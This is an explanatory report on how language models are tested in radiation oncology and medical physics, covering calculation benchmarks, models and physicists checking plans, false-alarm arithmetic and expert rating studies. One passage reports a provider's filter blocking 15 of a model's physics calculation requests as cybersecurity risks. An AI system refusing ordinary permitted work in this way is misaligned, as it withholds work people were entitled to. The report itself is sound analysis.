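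### When the reference answer departs from its source

The grading program marked nine answers from the four best models wrong, and Nusrat read all nine. Five contained real mistakes, including three misplaced decimal points that made a dose ten times too large or too small. The other four followed NCRP Report 151, the American guidance on shielding treatment rooms, on two points where the reference answers differ from it or the problem doesn't specify a number.

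One of these points concerns walls outside the direct beam. Such a wall has to stop both radiation leaking from the machine's head and radiation scattered by the patient, and the physicist calculates a thickness for each. If the two thicknesses are close, the wall gets the larger one plus one half-value layer, the thickness that halves the radiation. NCRP Report 151 uses the half-value layer for leakage, which penetrates more than scatter. The test used the half-value layer for whichever source needed the thicker wall. In two published examples, the test's method makes the wall about 1.3% thinner, which is outside the 1% tolerance.

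The other point is that, for scattered radiation, the problems don't give the share of the time that the beam points in a particular direction. The reference answers use 1, as does one of the equations in NCRP Report 151, but the report's worked examples use 1/4 when the scattering angle is 30°. At that angle, using 1/4 instead of 1 makes the wall 5% to 28% thinner.

Nusrat had checked the reference answers with a second program, and the two programs agreed on 60,000 problems. Both followed the same written specification, so comparing them couldn't reveal a mistake in the specification. Accepting the answers that follow NCRP Report 151 would raise the scores of Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 100% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 99.8%, but it wouldn't change which models differ significantly from one another.

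Medical physicists have not yet reviewed the problems or taken the test under the same conditions as the models. Nusrat plans to have them do both. Until then, the scores have no human baseline, and it is unclear how many physicists would forget the inverse-square correction.

### Checking a colleague's calculation

For five of the ten problem types, Nusrat also had the models check a colleague's work. Half of the calculations were correct, and the other half each contained one planted error. The models saw either the full worksheet or only the final result, together with all the inputs. A false alarm is a correct calculation that the model calls wrong.

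| Model | Calculation score | Errors caught, worksheet | False alarms, worksheet | Errors caught, result only | False alarms, result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 100% | 1% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 99% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99% | 1% | 99% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7% | 99% | 2% | 99% | 11% |
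| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5% | 90% | 3% | 95% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 100% | 0% | 97% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.0% | 95% | 42% | 92% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.7% | 83% | 5% | 97% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8% | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5% | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 69% | 61% | 95% | 71% |

The four models with the highest calculation scores were also excellent at checking worksheets, but among the lower-scoring models, calculation scores predicted checking performance poorly. gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large 3 scored within a point of each other on calculation, but gpt-oss-120b wrongly flagged errors in 5% of the correct worksheets and Mistral Large 3 in 67%.

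Claude Fable 5.1 has a middling calculation score but did as well as the leaders at checking. Most of its failures had little to do with physics. Its provider's filter blocked 15 of the 300 calculation requests as cybersecurity risks, and another 11 answers broke off early.

The detection rates are high partly because many of the errors were large. Of the planted errors, 85% changed the result by at least 5%, and more than half changed it by over 20%. A rule that flags any result outside the usual range, without calculating anything, would catch 37% of the errors and wrongly flag 5% of the correct results.

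Nusrat then tested the inverse-square correction separately on six of the models, with 20 new sets of numbers. Three of the strongest models caught the omission in all 20 worksheets. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, missed it only when it couldn't see the working. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 17 of the faulty worksheets, which is unsurprising because it made the same omission in all 20 of its own calculations. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own calculations but still accepted 16 worksheets that left it out. A model that can do a calculation may therefore miss the error when a colleague does it wrong.

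When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was given only the final number, it accepted all 20 wrong results and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones, each time proposing the wrong number instead. A checker who shares a colleague's misconception will confirm the mistake. TG-114, the AAPM's guidance on second checks of monitor units, therefore recommends checking with an independent method that uses its own data.

### How often physicists catch errors in plans

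Physicists check whole treatment plans as well as calculations. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which five physicists from one cancer center reviewed 20 prostate plans from an automated planning system. Users enter the prescription and safety margins by hand, and the researchers deliberately entered wrong values for five of the patients.

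Two plans prescribed 66 gray instead of the standard 60. Four of the five physicists caught the one in the first ten plans, and three caught the one in the second ten. Together they caught the error in 7 of 10 chances, or 70%, but the paper reports 80%.

The discrepancy may come from the paper's text, which mentions two wrong prescriptions in the second ten plans, although its list of the plans has only one. If there were two, and three physicists caught both while the other two missed both, the rate would be 67%. It would be 80% only if the other two had each caught one, which the paper doesn't report. With only ten chances to catch a wrong prescription, a rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. None of the physicists flagged a correct prescription as wrong.

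The physicists did much worse on margins. Planners add a margin around the region to be treated, to allow for movement and small errors in the patient's position. The rule for these patients was 4 mm at the back of the prostate and 6 mm everywhere else, but four of the plans had 3 mm on all sides. Two physicists never commented on the margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but passed only 13%, 31% and 63% of the 16 plans with correct margins, which works out to 14, 11 and 6 false alarms.

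A margin that is a few millimeters too small is hard to see in a three-dimensional shape. Two of the three physicists measured the margin with an on-screen ruler, and the third recreated it in a different program, which draws margins slightly differently. The error didn't show in the dose either, because the system had planned for the smaller region and met its goals there. Over the correct region, the minimum dose to 98% of the prostate target was 56.2 gray instead of 59.0, below the required minimum of 57. In the second ten plans, the names of the wrong regions contained "NonStandardMargin", but this did not improve the results.

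Records of real errors give a lower detection rate. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, examined three years of reports of potentially serious near misses at one institution. They found 180 errors that plan review had caught or could have caught. Of these, 125 went through the review, which caught 47 (38%).

The records leave out errors that nobody noticed, so this figure makes the review look better than it was. They may also leave out errors that physicists corrected without reporting, which would make it look worse.

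Later papers often cite a higher rate of 67% for Gopan, but that figure comes from a different study, *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018). Eight physicists reviewed six mock charts with 17 planted errors. They had 113 chances in all to catch an error and did so in 67% of them. They caught 92% of planned doses that differed from the prescription, but none noticed when a plan used the wrong CT scan.

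Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, describe this as a set of plans containing 113 errors. They also report that an earlier study by Ford and colleagues found that plan review catches 63% of errors. Xia, LaHurd and colleagues (2020), in *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist*, give 67% for what seems to be the same result.

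Reviewing plans as a group doesn't necessarily help. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* cites a blinded study of weekly chart rounds, where a department reviews its plans together. Participants caught 55% of simulated errors. In a meeting, everyone may overlook the same detail because nobody has the task of checking it, whereas every physicist in the 2023 exam vote had answered every question.

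### Adding a checklist

Physicists might miss fewer errors if they had a list of things to check. In the experiment by Nealon and colleagues, eight physicists reviewed ten automatically generated plans, five of which contained an error. They caught 27 of 40 errors (68%). At least two weeks later, they reviewed ten other plans with a 90-item checklist and caught 35 of 40 (88%). The improvement was especially large for plans whose overall dose was too high or too low, where detection rose from 25% to 75%. But the physicists had more practice by then, which may account for some of the improvement.

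A second experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning residents to work with or without a checklist, shortened to 18 items. The eight residents without it caught 21 of 40 errors (53%), and the six with it caught 21 of 30 (70%). With so few people, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Some residents in the checklist group also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the more careful ones.

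The participants in both experiments had access to training videos about errors the planning system could make. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023), physicists believed they were testing how easy the software was to use, and nobody had told them there might be errors. The researchers had deleted ten slices from the outline of a region to be treated. After a software bug forced them to restart the test, every physicist missed the gap. On average, they rated their confidence in using the system at 4 out of 5. Only four physicists took part, and they weren't used to being responsible for checking outlines, so this is weak evidence about how often physicists miss such gaps. It does suggest that people who expect errors may find more of them.

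### Why these rates can't be compared with the models' rates

GPT-6.1 Sol caught 99% of the errors in worksheets, and physicists caught 38% of the errors in the near-miss reports. These were very different tasks, so the figures don't show that the model is the better checker.

| Study | Who checked | What they checked | How many contained errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nusrat | 12 models | Calculation worksheets | Half | 69% to 100% |
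| Gopan and colleagues, 2016 | Physicists at one institution | Plans for real patients | Unknown | 38% |
| Gopan and colleagues, 2018 | 8 physicists | Mock charts | All | 67% |
| Nealon and colleagues, 2022 | 8 physicists | Automatically generated plans | Half | 68%, or 88% with a checklist |
| Court and colleagues, prescriptions | 5 physicists | Automatically generated plans | 2 of 20 | 70% |
| Court and colleagues, margins | 5 physicists | Automatically generated plans | 4 of 20 | 60% |

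The models checked for mostly large mistakes in formulas and arithmetic. Recalculating would not reveal many of the physicists' errors, just as it would not reveal that a correctly calculated dose was based on the wrong patient's scan.

The models also received every relevant number, all of them correct, in a page or two of text. The physicists had to open the plan, look through images and records, and decide what to check. Two physicists in the margin study missed the errors because they never checked the margins. They would surely have seen the problem if they had read "3 mm" in a note next to a rule of "4 mm and 6 mm". A model might miss as many margin errors as they did if it had to find the margin in a planning system.

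A detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a checker who marks everything as wrong will catch every error. Mistral Large 3 caught 96% of the errors in worksheets, more than physicists did in any of these studies, but it rejected two-thirds of the correct worksheets. The published summaries of both studies by Gopan don't include a false-alarm rate for the physicists.

A fair comparison would have physicists and models do the same task. Nusrat's plan to have physicists answer MedPhysBench problems would provide one for calculations. For plan review, a model would need the same instructions and access to the same planning system as the physicists.

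### When errors are rare

Half of the calculations that the models checked in MedPhysBench were wrong, but errors are much less common in a hospital. Xia and colleagues counted the errors that radiation therapists found in plans and charts at the Cleveland Clinic. The rate fell from 3.4% of plans to 1.5% after the clinic introduced an automatic checking program, and the rate of serious errors and near misses fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. These figures include only the errors that someone noticed, but they suggest that 1% is a reasonable figure for an example.

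Suppose that a share p of calculations is wrong, and that a checker catches a share s of the wrong ones and raises false alarms on a share f of the correct ones. The share of alarms that point to a real error is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

When Claude Opus 5.5 sees only the final result of a calculation, it catches 99.3% of errors and wrongly flags 4% of correct calculations. If 100 of 10,000 calculations were wrong, it would catch about 99 of them but would also flag 396 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only 99 of the 495 flagged calculations, or 20%, would actually be wrong.

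| Checker | Errors caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, result only | 97 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, worksheet | 100 | 66 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, result only | 99 | 396 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, result only | 99 | 1,056 | 9% |
| Mistral Large 3, result only | 90 | 8,382 | 1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 catch almost the same number of errors, but a calculation that Sonnet flags is less than half as likely to be wrong as one that Opus flags. If only 0.1% of calculations were wrong, about 2% of those Opus flags would contain a real error, down from 20%.

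These figures assume that the rates from the test would hold in a hospital, where errors may be smaller and harder to find. Even if they do, the test was too small to measure very low false-alarm rates. GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms on 150 correct results, but its true rate could be as high as 2.4%. Nusrat calculates that, at that rate, as few as 28% of its alarms might be real. A researcher would need about 300 correct calculations without a false alarm to be fairly sure that the rate is below 1%, because a checker with a 1% rate would raise none in 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

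The same formula applies to people. The three physicists who checked margins caught every error but also flagged 31 of 48 correct plans. If 1% of margins were wrong, fewer than 2% of the plans they flagged would contain an error, and colleagues would probably start to ignore their warnings.

Whether a low share matters depends on what happens after an alarm. A hospital might accept rechecking five calculations to find one serious error, but it would be less willing to use a checker whose alarms introduce new errors. All 16 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's false alarms on final results came with a wrong "correction", so anyone who accepted one would have replaced a correct number with an incorrect one.

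### Recognizing a request that can't be met

Physicists and dosimetrists also have to decide whether a plan is good enough and whether a request is possible. *OpenGray* (Nusrat and Thind, 2026) tested these decisions with planning agents, which are programs that use a language model to create treatment plans. (This is Humza Nusrat, not Omar Nusrat, who wrote MedPhysBench.) The agents had to submit a plan or refer the request to a person, and the researchers knew the right decision in advance.

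Some requests were obviously impossible. One required at least 78 gray in nearly all of the target but no more than 77 gray anywhere in the body. Others could be recognized as impossible only through a calculation. In these, part of the target overlapped with the jawbone, which has its own dose limit. Suppose that 100 small cubes of tissue belong to both, and that at most 30 cubes of the target may get too little dose and at most 40 cubes of the jawbone may get too much. Each shared cube must get either too little dose for the target or too much for the jawbone, but at most 70 cubes may do so. No plan can therefore meet both goals.

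An agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for every planning decision chose correctly 92.1% of the time on average. It referred nearly all of the obviously impossible requests, but only 5 of the 20 requests with an overlap. In a second system, the model reviewed each request once before passing it to an ordinary planning script. That system was right 95.4% of the time overall and referred 10 of the 20. Each case summary contained all the numbers the models needed. A simple program that checked for these contradictions referred 9 of the 10 overlap requests, though it can find only the kinds of conflict its developers anticipated.

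This weakness was hard to see in the averages because the overlap requests made up only 9% of the score. A script that never referred anything to a person still scored 60%. Submitting a plan for a difficult but possible request also counted as a correct decision, even if the plan was poor. Of these plans, 24% missed a required dose goal, although the researchers had a stored plan for each case that met all the required goals. OpenGray has no scores from physicists, so it is unclear how many of them would spot an overlap before trying to plan around it.

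Nusrat and Thind also examined the records of SAGE, an agent that planned high-dose brain treatments for real patients. In 35 of 39 runs, it met every goal. In the other four, the same goal failed on every attempt until the agent reached its limit of ten. The agent correctly named the failing goals in all 88 of its replies, but it had no way to stop and request help.

In one of the four runs, the agent's instructions were to write "not feasible with priorities" if the maximum dose was still too high after four attempts, but it never wrote this. It had access to only its three most recent attempts and had no record of how many it had made. On its seventh attempt, it counted three and concluded that it was too early to give up.

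## How are answers compared when experts may disagree?

An answer key works only if each question has one right answer, but many treatment decisions in radiation oncology don't. Ding and colleagues point out that several treatments can be reasonable for the same diagnosis, depending on the hospital's usual practice, the patient's other illnesses and the advice of other specialists. They describe a model trained on patient records to propose treatments, and clinicians found more than 60% of its proposals acceptable. Scoring the model only against the treatment each patient received could have counted some of those acceptable proposals as wrong.

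Researchers test models on questions where experts may disagree by asking experts to write answers, rate answers, or both. The experts in the main studies are radiation oncologists, so the human scores reflect physicians rather than medical physicists.

### How a rating study works

Researchers first decide whether to get the human answers from experts, who answer the same questions as the model, or from the treatment that a hospital chose. In some studies, experts grade only the model's answers, so the ratings have no human baseline.

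If both people and models have written answers, the researchers mix them and hide who wrote each one, since a rater's opinion of AI might otherwise affect the grades. They can check whether this worked by asking the raters to guess which answers came from a model.

The raters then grade each answer, usually on a numbered scale. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how researchers judge software that outlines organs and plans treatments. The scales it found had three, four or five points. Some measured how much editing a result needed, and one measured how satisfied the clinician was. An average of 3.5 can therefore mean different things in different studies.

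More than one person should grade each answer, because a single rater's scores can't show how much depends on the choice of rater.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two doctors read the same 50 answers and mark the ones they consider potentially harmful.

| | Doctor B: harmful | Doctor B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: harmful | 3 | 5 |
| Doctor A: safe | 5 | 37 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 answers, or 80%. But each doctor marks only 16% of the answers as harmful, so they would often agree that an answer is safe even if they marked answers at random. The agreement expected by chance is

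0.16 × 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.73.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.80 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.26.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. If each doctor had marked half of the answers as harmful and they had still agreed on 40, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60.

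Kappa can be low even when raters almost never disagree. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* (2026), raters graded 110 chatbot answers to patients' questions about vascular surgery and anesthesia. On two clinical scales, they gave identical scores to all but two answers, yet kappa was only 0.49. Nearly all the answers had the same score, so the agreement expected by chance was very high.

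For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation instead. It is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, with a maximum of 1. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026), three reviewers rated 900 answers to questions drawn from a German guideline on oral cancer. The correlation for accuracy was 0.96 for the average of the three reviewers' ratings. For a single reviewer, it would be about 0.89, which is still high.

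By contrast, in *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* (2026), clinicians rated models' answers to emergency patients on four qualities, and the correlations between their ratings ranged from −0.18 to 0.05. The clinicians gave positive ratings to 65% to 79% of the answers, depending on the quality, but didn't agree on which answers were better.

The reviewers of the oral cancer answers could compare them with a guideline, which probably explains some of the difference. They also rated six models. If some models were much worse than others, the reviewers would have agreed more easily on which answers were bad.

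### Real questions from ten hospitals

Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, had people and a model answer the same questions. In 2024, they asked radiation oncologists at ten European hospitals to submit questions from their daily work that they would ask an AI assistant. Sixteen physicians submitted 133 questions, and the researchers randomly selected 50.

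Three radiation oncologists, each with at least ten years' experience, answered all 50 questions as if a colleague had asked them by email. They could look things up but not use generative AI. The model was Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model. The researchers ran it on a desktop computer so that a hospital using it would not have to send data to an outside company.

The physician who had asked each question rated the four answers without knowing who wrote them, and so did a second physician. They graded quality from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), marked answers that could cause harm if someone acted on them, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. These are the ratings from the physicians who asked the questions:

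| | Three experts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 3.63 | 3.38 |
| Potentially harmful answers | 19 of 150 (13%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Median length | 17 words | 36 words |
| Raters guessed the author correctly | 78% | 72% |

Neither the difference in quality (p = 0.26) nor the difference in harmful answers (p = 0.63) was statistically significant. Dennstädt and colleagues conclude that the model answered about as well as the experts. The data are compatible with that, but 50 questions are too few to establish it. The model's true rate of harmful answers could be from about 8% to 29%, and the upper end is more than twice the experts' rate.

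The model's median score was 4.00, higher than the experts' 3.67, but its average was lower. Most of its answers were good, but the physicians rated ten of the 50 as bad or very bad. Not counting ties, its answer was the worst of the four on nine questions and the best on two. A doctor who relied on the model would probably care more about the bad answers than the median.

The experts also differed from one another. One scored significantly higher than the model. Physicians marked four of one expert's answers as potentially harmful, seven of another's and eight of the third's. The model also had eight. Either experienced oncologists often give dangerous advice by email, or some raters marked advice as harmful when they merely disagreed with it. Nobody checked what would have happened to a patient, so we can't tell which from this study.

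Dennstädt and colleagues still advise against using such models as general assistants in clinics. They expect a trained doctor to recognize critical decisions and know when to admit uncertainty, whereas models invent facts. They think an AI that helps decide how to treat cancer should perform well above the level of some physicians. The model they tested is now old, and they expected newer ones to soon outperform most experts in similar tests.

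### An exam score beside ratings of written cases

The American College of Radiology's in-training exam for residents covers all of radiation oncology, including physics. In *Benchmarking ChatGPT-4 on ACR Radiation Oncology In-Training (TXIT) Exam*, Huang, Gomaa and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 293 questions from the 2021 exam that don't require seeing an image. It scored 74% through the ChatGPT website in April 2023 and averaged 79% in August, when the researchers started a new conversation for each question. GPT-3.5 scored 62% under the August conditions.

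GPT-4's score depended heavily on the topic. In the April test, it got 87% of the physics questions right, but only 41% of those on gynecological cancers and one of the six on brachytherapy. On a question about how much of a 10-curie iridium source is left after 100 days, GPT-4 wrote the correct formula but calculated 2.8 curies instead of 4.1.

Trainees' scores provide a human baseline for this kind of exam. Medical Xpress' *Evaluating the performance of AI-based large language models in radiation oncology* (2024) describes a study by Nikhil Thaker and colleagues, who compared several models with trainees on 300 questions. GPT-4-turbo scored highest among the models, at 74.2%. The models tended to do well in statistics and worse in clinical areas.

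In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, first posted in August 2025, Dinç, Sarkar and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same 2021 exam, this time including the seven questions that require an image. GPT-5 averaged 92.8% over five attempts. It scored at least 95% on physics and 75% on gynecological cancers, but answered only two of the seven image questions correctly.

GPT-5 also proposed treatments for 60 patients from 2025, whose records two physicians had condensed into short written cases. Four senior radiation oncologists from a university hospital rated GPT-5's two-line summary of each plan from 1 (not clinically justifiable) to 4 (fully correct or complete). The average ratings were 3.24 for correctness and 3.59 for completeness.

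GPT-5's average grade of 3.24 out of 4 on patient cases can't be compared directly with its 92.8% on the exam. The exam score is the share of questions it answered correctly, while the grade is on a scale that starts at 1, so 3.24 out of 4 is not equivalent to 81% correct. No doctor's plans were rated the same way, so it is also unclear whether a radiation oncologist would score higher or lower. Dinç and colleagues write that GPT-5's plans largely matched the treatments the patients received, but they give no percentage.

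### Why the four raters disagreed

The raters also marked hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible, in 24 of their 240 ratings. One rater marked a hallucination in each of 24 cases, and none did in the other 36.

Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, compares every pair of raters. With four raters there are six pairs. All six agree when nobody marks a hallucination, but only three agree when one rater does. The average agreement is

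(36 × 1 + 24 × 0.5) / 60 = 0.80.

Because 10% of the ratings were marks, chance agreement is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, and so

κ = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11.

If each rater had marked 10% of cases at random, about three cases would have had two or more marks, but none did. One rater may have used the term more broadly than the others. GPT-5 repeatedly suggested the bone drug zoledronic acid on a schedule that doctors use for osteoporosis but not for cancer. All four raters agreed that this advice was wrong, but three called it incorrect and the fourth called it a hallucination.

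Fleiss' kappa was also close to zero for correctness (0.08) and completeness (−0.02). These values may overstate the disagreement, because Fleiss' kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 4, and most plans scored high.

Dinç and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the variety of acceptable treatments. In one case, GPT-5 recommended treating a low-risk prostate cancer. Some raters considered this overtreatment because guidelines also allow doctors to monitor such tumors, while others accepted it because the patient had asked for treatment. The explanation fits this case well, but raters can also disagree because one of them overlooked something, and kappa doesn't distinguish between these causes.

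The oncologists agreed so little that the ranking of small groups of cases isn't reliable. Plans for recurrent rectal or anal cancer averaged 2.33 across only three cases, and plans for intermediate-risk prostate cancer averaged 3.83 across only two. The average over all 240 ratings is steadier, although a different four oncologists might have been consistently stricter or more lenient.

### Why the researchers still ask for expert oversight

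Dinç and colleagues argue that a high exam score doesn't make a model safe, since even a small error rate can be unacceptable when the errors affect patients. They found serious errors in the five lowest-rated plans (8% of the cases). Three recommended the wrong radiation treatment and two the wrong drugs. Another 14 plans had smaller problems, such as a wrong radiation dose or a nonstandard chemotherapy. Dinç and colleagues add that GPT-5 is not validated as a medical device and that a later version may behave differently from the one they tested.

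These are good reasons not to let GPT-5 decide alone, but they don't show that oversight would catch the errors. The raters in this study were looking for mistakes and still disagreed about many plans, and physicists miss errors in plan review too. To find out how much oversight helps, researchers would have to compare the final decisions of doctors who use the model with those of doctors who don't. Dinç and colleagues propose a similar trial in tumor boards, where specialists meet to agree on a patient's treatment.

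### High marks on both kinds of question

*Benchmark-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT and Gemini in Radiation Oncology* (Mohammed, Kruschel and colleagues, July 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and a version of Google's Gemini on 70 multiple-choice questions and 25 open questions. Three radiation oncologists, with a median of 13 years' experience, rated the answers to the open questions from 1 to 5. The raters knew that AI had written all the answers, but not which model had written each one.

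| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice items | 66 of 70 (94.3%) | 68 of 70 (97.1%) |
| Correctness of open answers | 4.71 | 4.67 |
| Usefulness of open answers | 4.63 | 4.64 |

Gemini's two-question lead on the multiple-choice questions means little, especially since Mohammed and colleagues think one of its answers was marked correct only because of an error in the answer key. On the open questions, ratings differed significantly between questions but not between models.

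No rating was below 3. The questions came from an earlier benchmark by Dennstädt's group. The group's 2023 test also had 25 open questions, and radiation oncologists rated only 12 of GPT-3.5's answers acceptable or better. The two tests had different raters, and the newer models may have seen the questions in training, but the improvement is too large to attribute only to stricter raters in the earlier test.

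The models' shortcomings are easier to see in the few lower scores than in the averages. An answer can be correct throughout and still make the most important point hard to find. For example, one question was about a patient with advanced lung cancer who was too weak to work and needed occasional help. Both models listed suitable tests and treatments and correctly advised against giving chemotherapy and radiation together. But neither gave enough weight to the doctor's first task, which is to find out whether the weakness comes from the tumor, in which case treatment might reverse it, or from other illnesses.

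Nobody rated human answers in this study either. The averages were around 4.7 out of 5, so a doctor could not have scored much higher.

### What agreement with experts means in the Gray Zone cases

The *International Journal of Radiation Oncology, Biology, Physics*, known as the Red Journal, publishes "Gray Zone" cases, for which guidelines and evidence give no clear answer. Three to five experts each recommend a treatment, and other experts vote for the one they prefer. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 15 cases from 2022.

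The experts often disagreed. Their vote was unanimous in only one case, and in six cases no recommendation got more than half the votes. For a woman whose breast cancer had returned in the opposite armpit, the five recommendations got 40%, 32%, 20%, 8% and 0% of the votes.

GPT-4 wrote its own recommendation for each case, then read the experts' recommendations and picked the one closest to its own and the one it considered best. Huang and colleagues used the votes those experts received as a rough measure of GPT-4's performance. Their published vote counts also show how well two simple strategies would have done.

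| Choice in each case | Average share of the votes |
|---|---|
| The most popular expert | 55.5% |
| The expert closest to GPT-4's own recommendation | 28.8% |
| An expert picked at random | 27.9% |
| GPT-4's favorite expert | 25.0% |

Huang and colleagues compare GPT-4's results with an average of 25.4% per expert and take its closeness to one expert or another as a sign that its recommendations are comparable to a human expert's. But GPT-4 could have done as well by choosing an expert at random, so the results show no sign of its preferences matching the profession's. GPT-4 itself also judged which expert it was closest to, and nobody reports checking those judgments systematically.

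A senior radiation oncologist rated the same recommendations much more favorably, giving them an average of 3.5 on a four-point scale for correctness and judging none clinically unjustifiable. In two cases, GPT-4's recommendation was closest to that of an expert who got no votes, and the oncologist still gave it full marks for correctness.

These results are compatible because the voters chose the treatment they liked best, while the physician looked for mistakes, and an unpopular treatment can be free of mistakes. A model that agrees with the majority may be useful to a doctor who wants to know what most colleagues would do. The physician's rating is more relevant to whether a plan is defensible, but it was one person's opinion.

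After reading the experts' recommendations, GPT-4 revised its own, and the physician gave all 15 revisions full marks for correctness. This shows that it could use good advice, which is easier than working out a treatment alone. A score for agreement does not count valuable points that no expert mentioned. The physician found such points in 12 of GPT-4's 15 original recommendations, including a possible drug interaction in a liver transplant patient.

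Average ratings from different studies can't be used to rank models. GPT-4 averaged 3.5 out of 4 for correctness in 2023, and GPT-5 averaged 3.24 on a similar scale at the same hospital in Erlangen in 2025. GPT-5 did far better on the exam, so its lower rating probably reflects different cases and raters.

A model's agreement with experts is easier to interpret when researchers also measure how often experts agree with each other. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* did this for 101 brain tumor cases. ChatGPT-4 made the same decision about radiotherapy as the tumor board in 76% of cases, and an independent specialist did so in 90%. A model that reached 90% would agree with the board as often as this specialist did, and its disagreements in the other 10% of cases would not necessarily be errors.

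### Do raters reward length and fluency?

A long, well-written answer can look more knowledgeable than a short one. In the study by Dennstädt and colleagues, the model's answers were about twice as long as the experts', even though its instructions asked for a very brief answer. The raters usually recognized which answers came from the model. Dennstädt and colleagues suspect that this was because of the length, and acknowledge that it may have biased the quality ratings.

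The bias could raise or lower the model's ratings, since raters may like detail but a physician who recognizes an AI's style may trust the answer less. Even with the extra length, the model's average was no higher than the experts', though the gap might have been wider without it.

Researchers can reduce the problem by making the answers look more alike. Mohammed and colleagues removed introductory phrases and headings before the rating, and Dinç and colleagues showed raters only two-line summaries. With only a short summary, a rater can't tell whether the model considered a patient's kidney disease and dismissed it or never noticed it. An editor could instead rewrite human and model answers to the same length and style, and a second expert could check that the content hadn't changed.

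### What a written case leaves out

Baroudi and colleagues warn that raters often lack information they would normally have, such as the physical exam and other images. Dennstädt and colleagues used questions from real clinics but could not include personal details about patients, which they call a considerable limitation.

Giving people and models the same text is fair for comparing them on that text, but it removes an advantage that doctors have at work. Choosing the facts for a written case, as two physicians did for GPT-5, is also part of a doctor's job.

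A better approach is to test models alongside a working team. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026) tested two locally run models on the cases of 17 patients. On whether to aim for a cure, Google's gemma-3-12b agreed with the board in 16 cases (94%) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b agreed in 10 (59%). The board aimed for a cure in 15 cases, so a program that always answered "cure" would have agreed with it 88% of the time.

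In one case, gemma-3-12b's output included a secondary finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. The board then added a follow-up examination to its recommendation.
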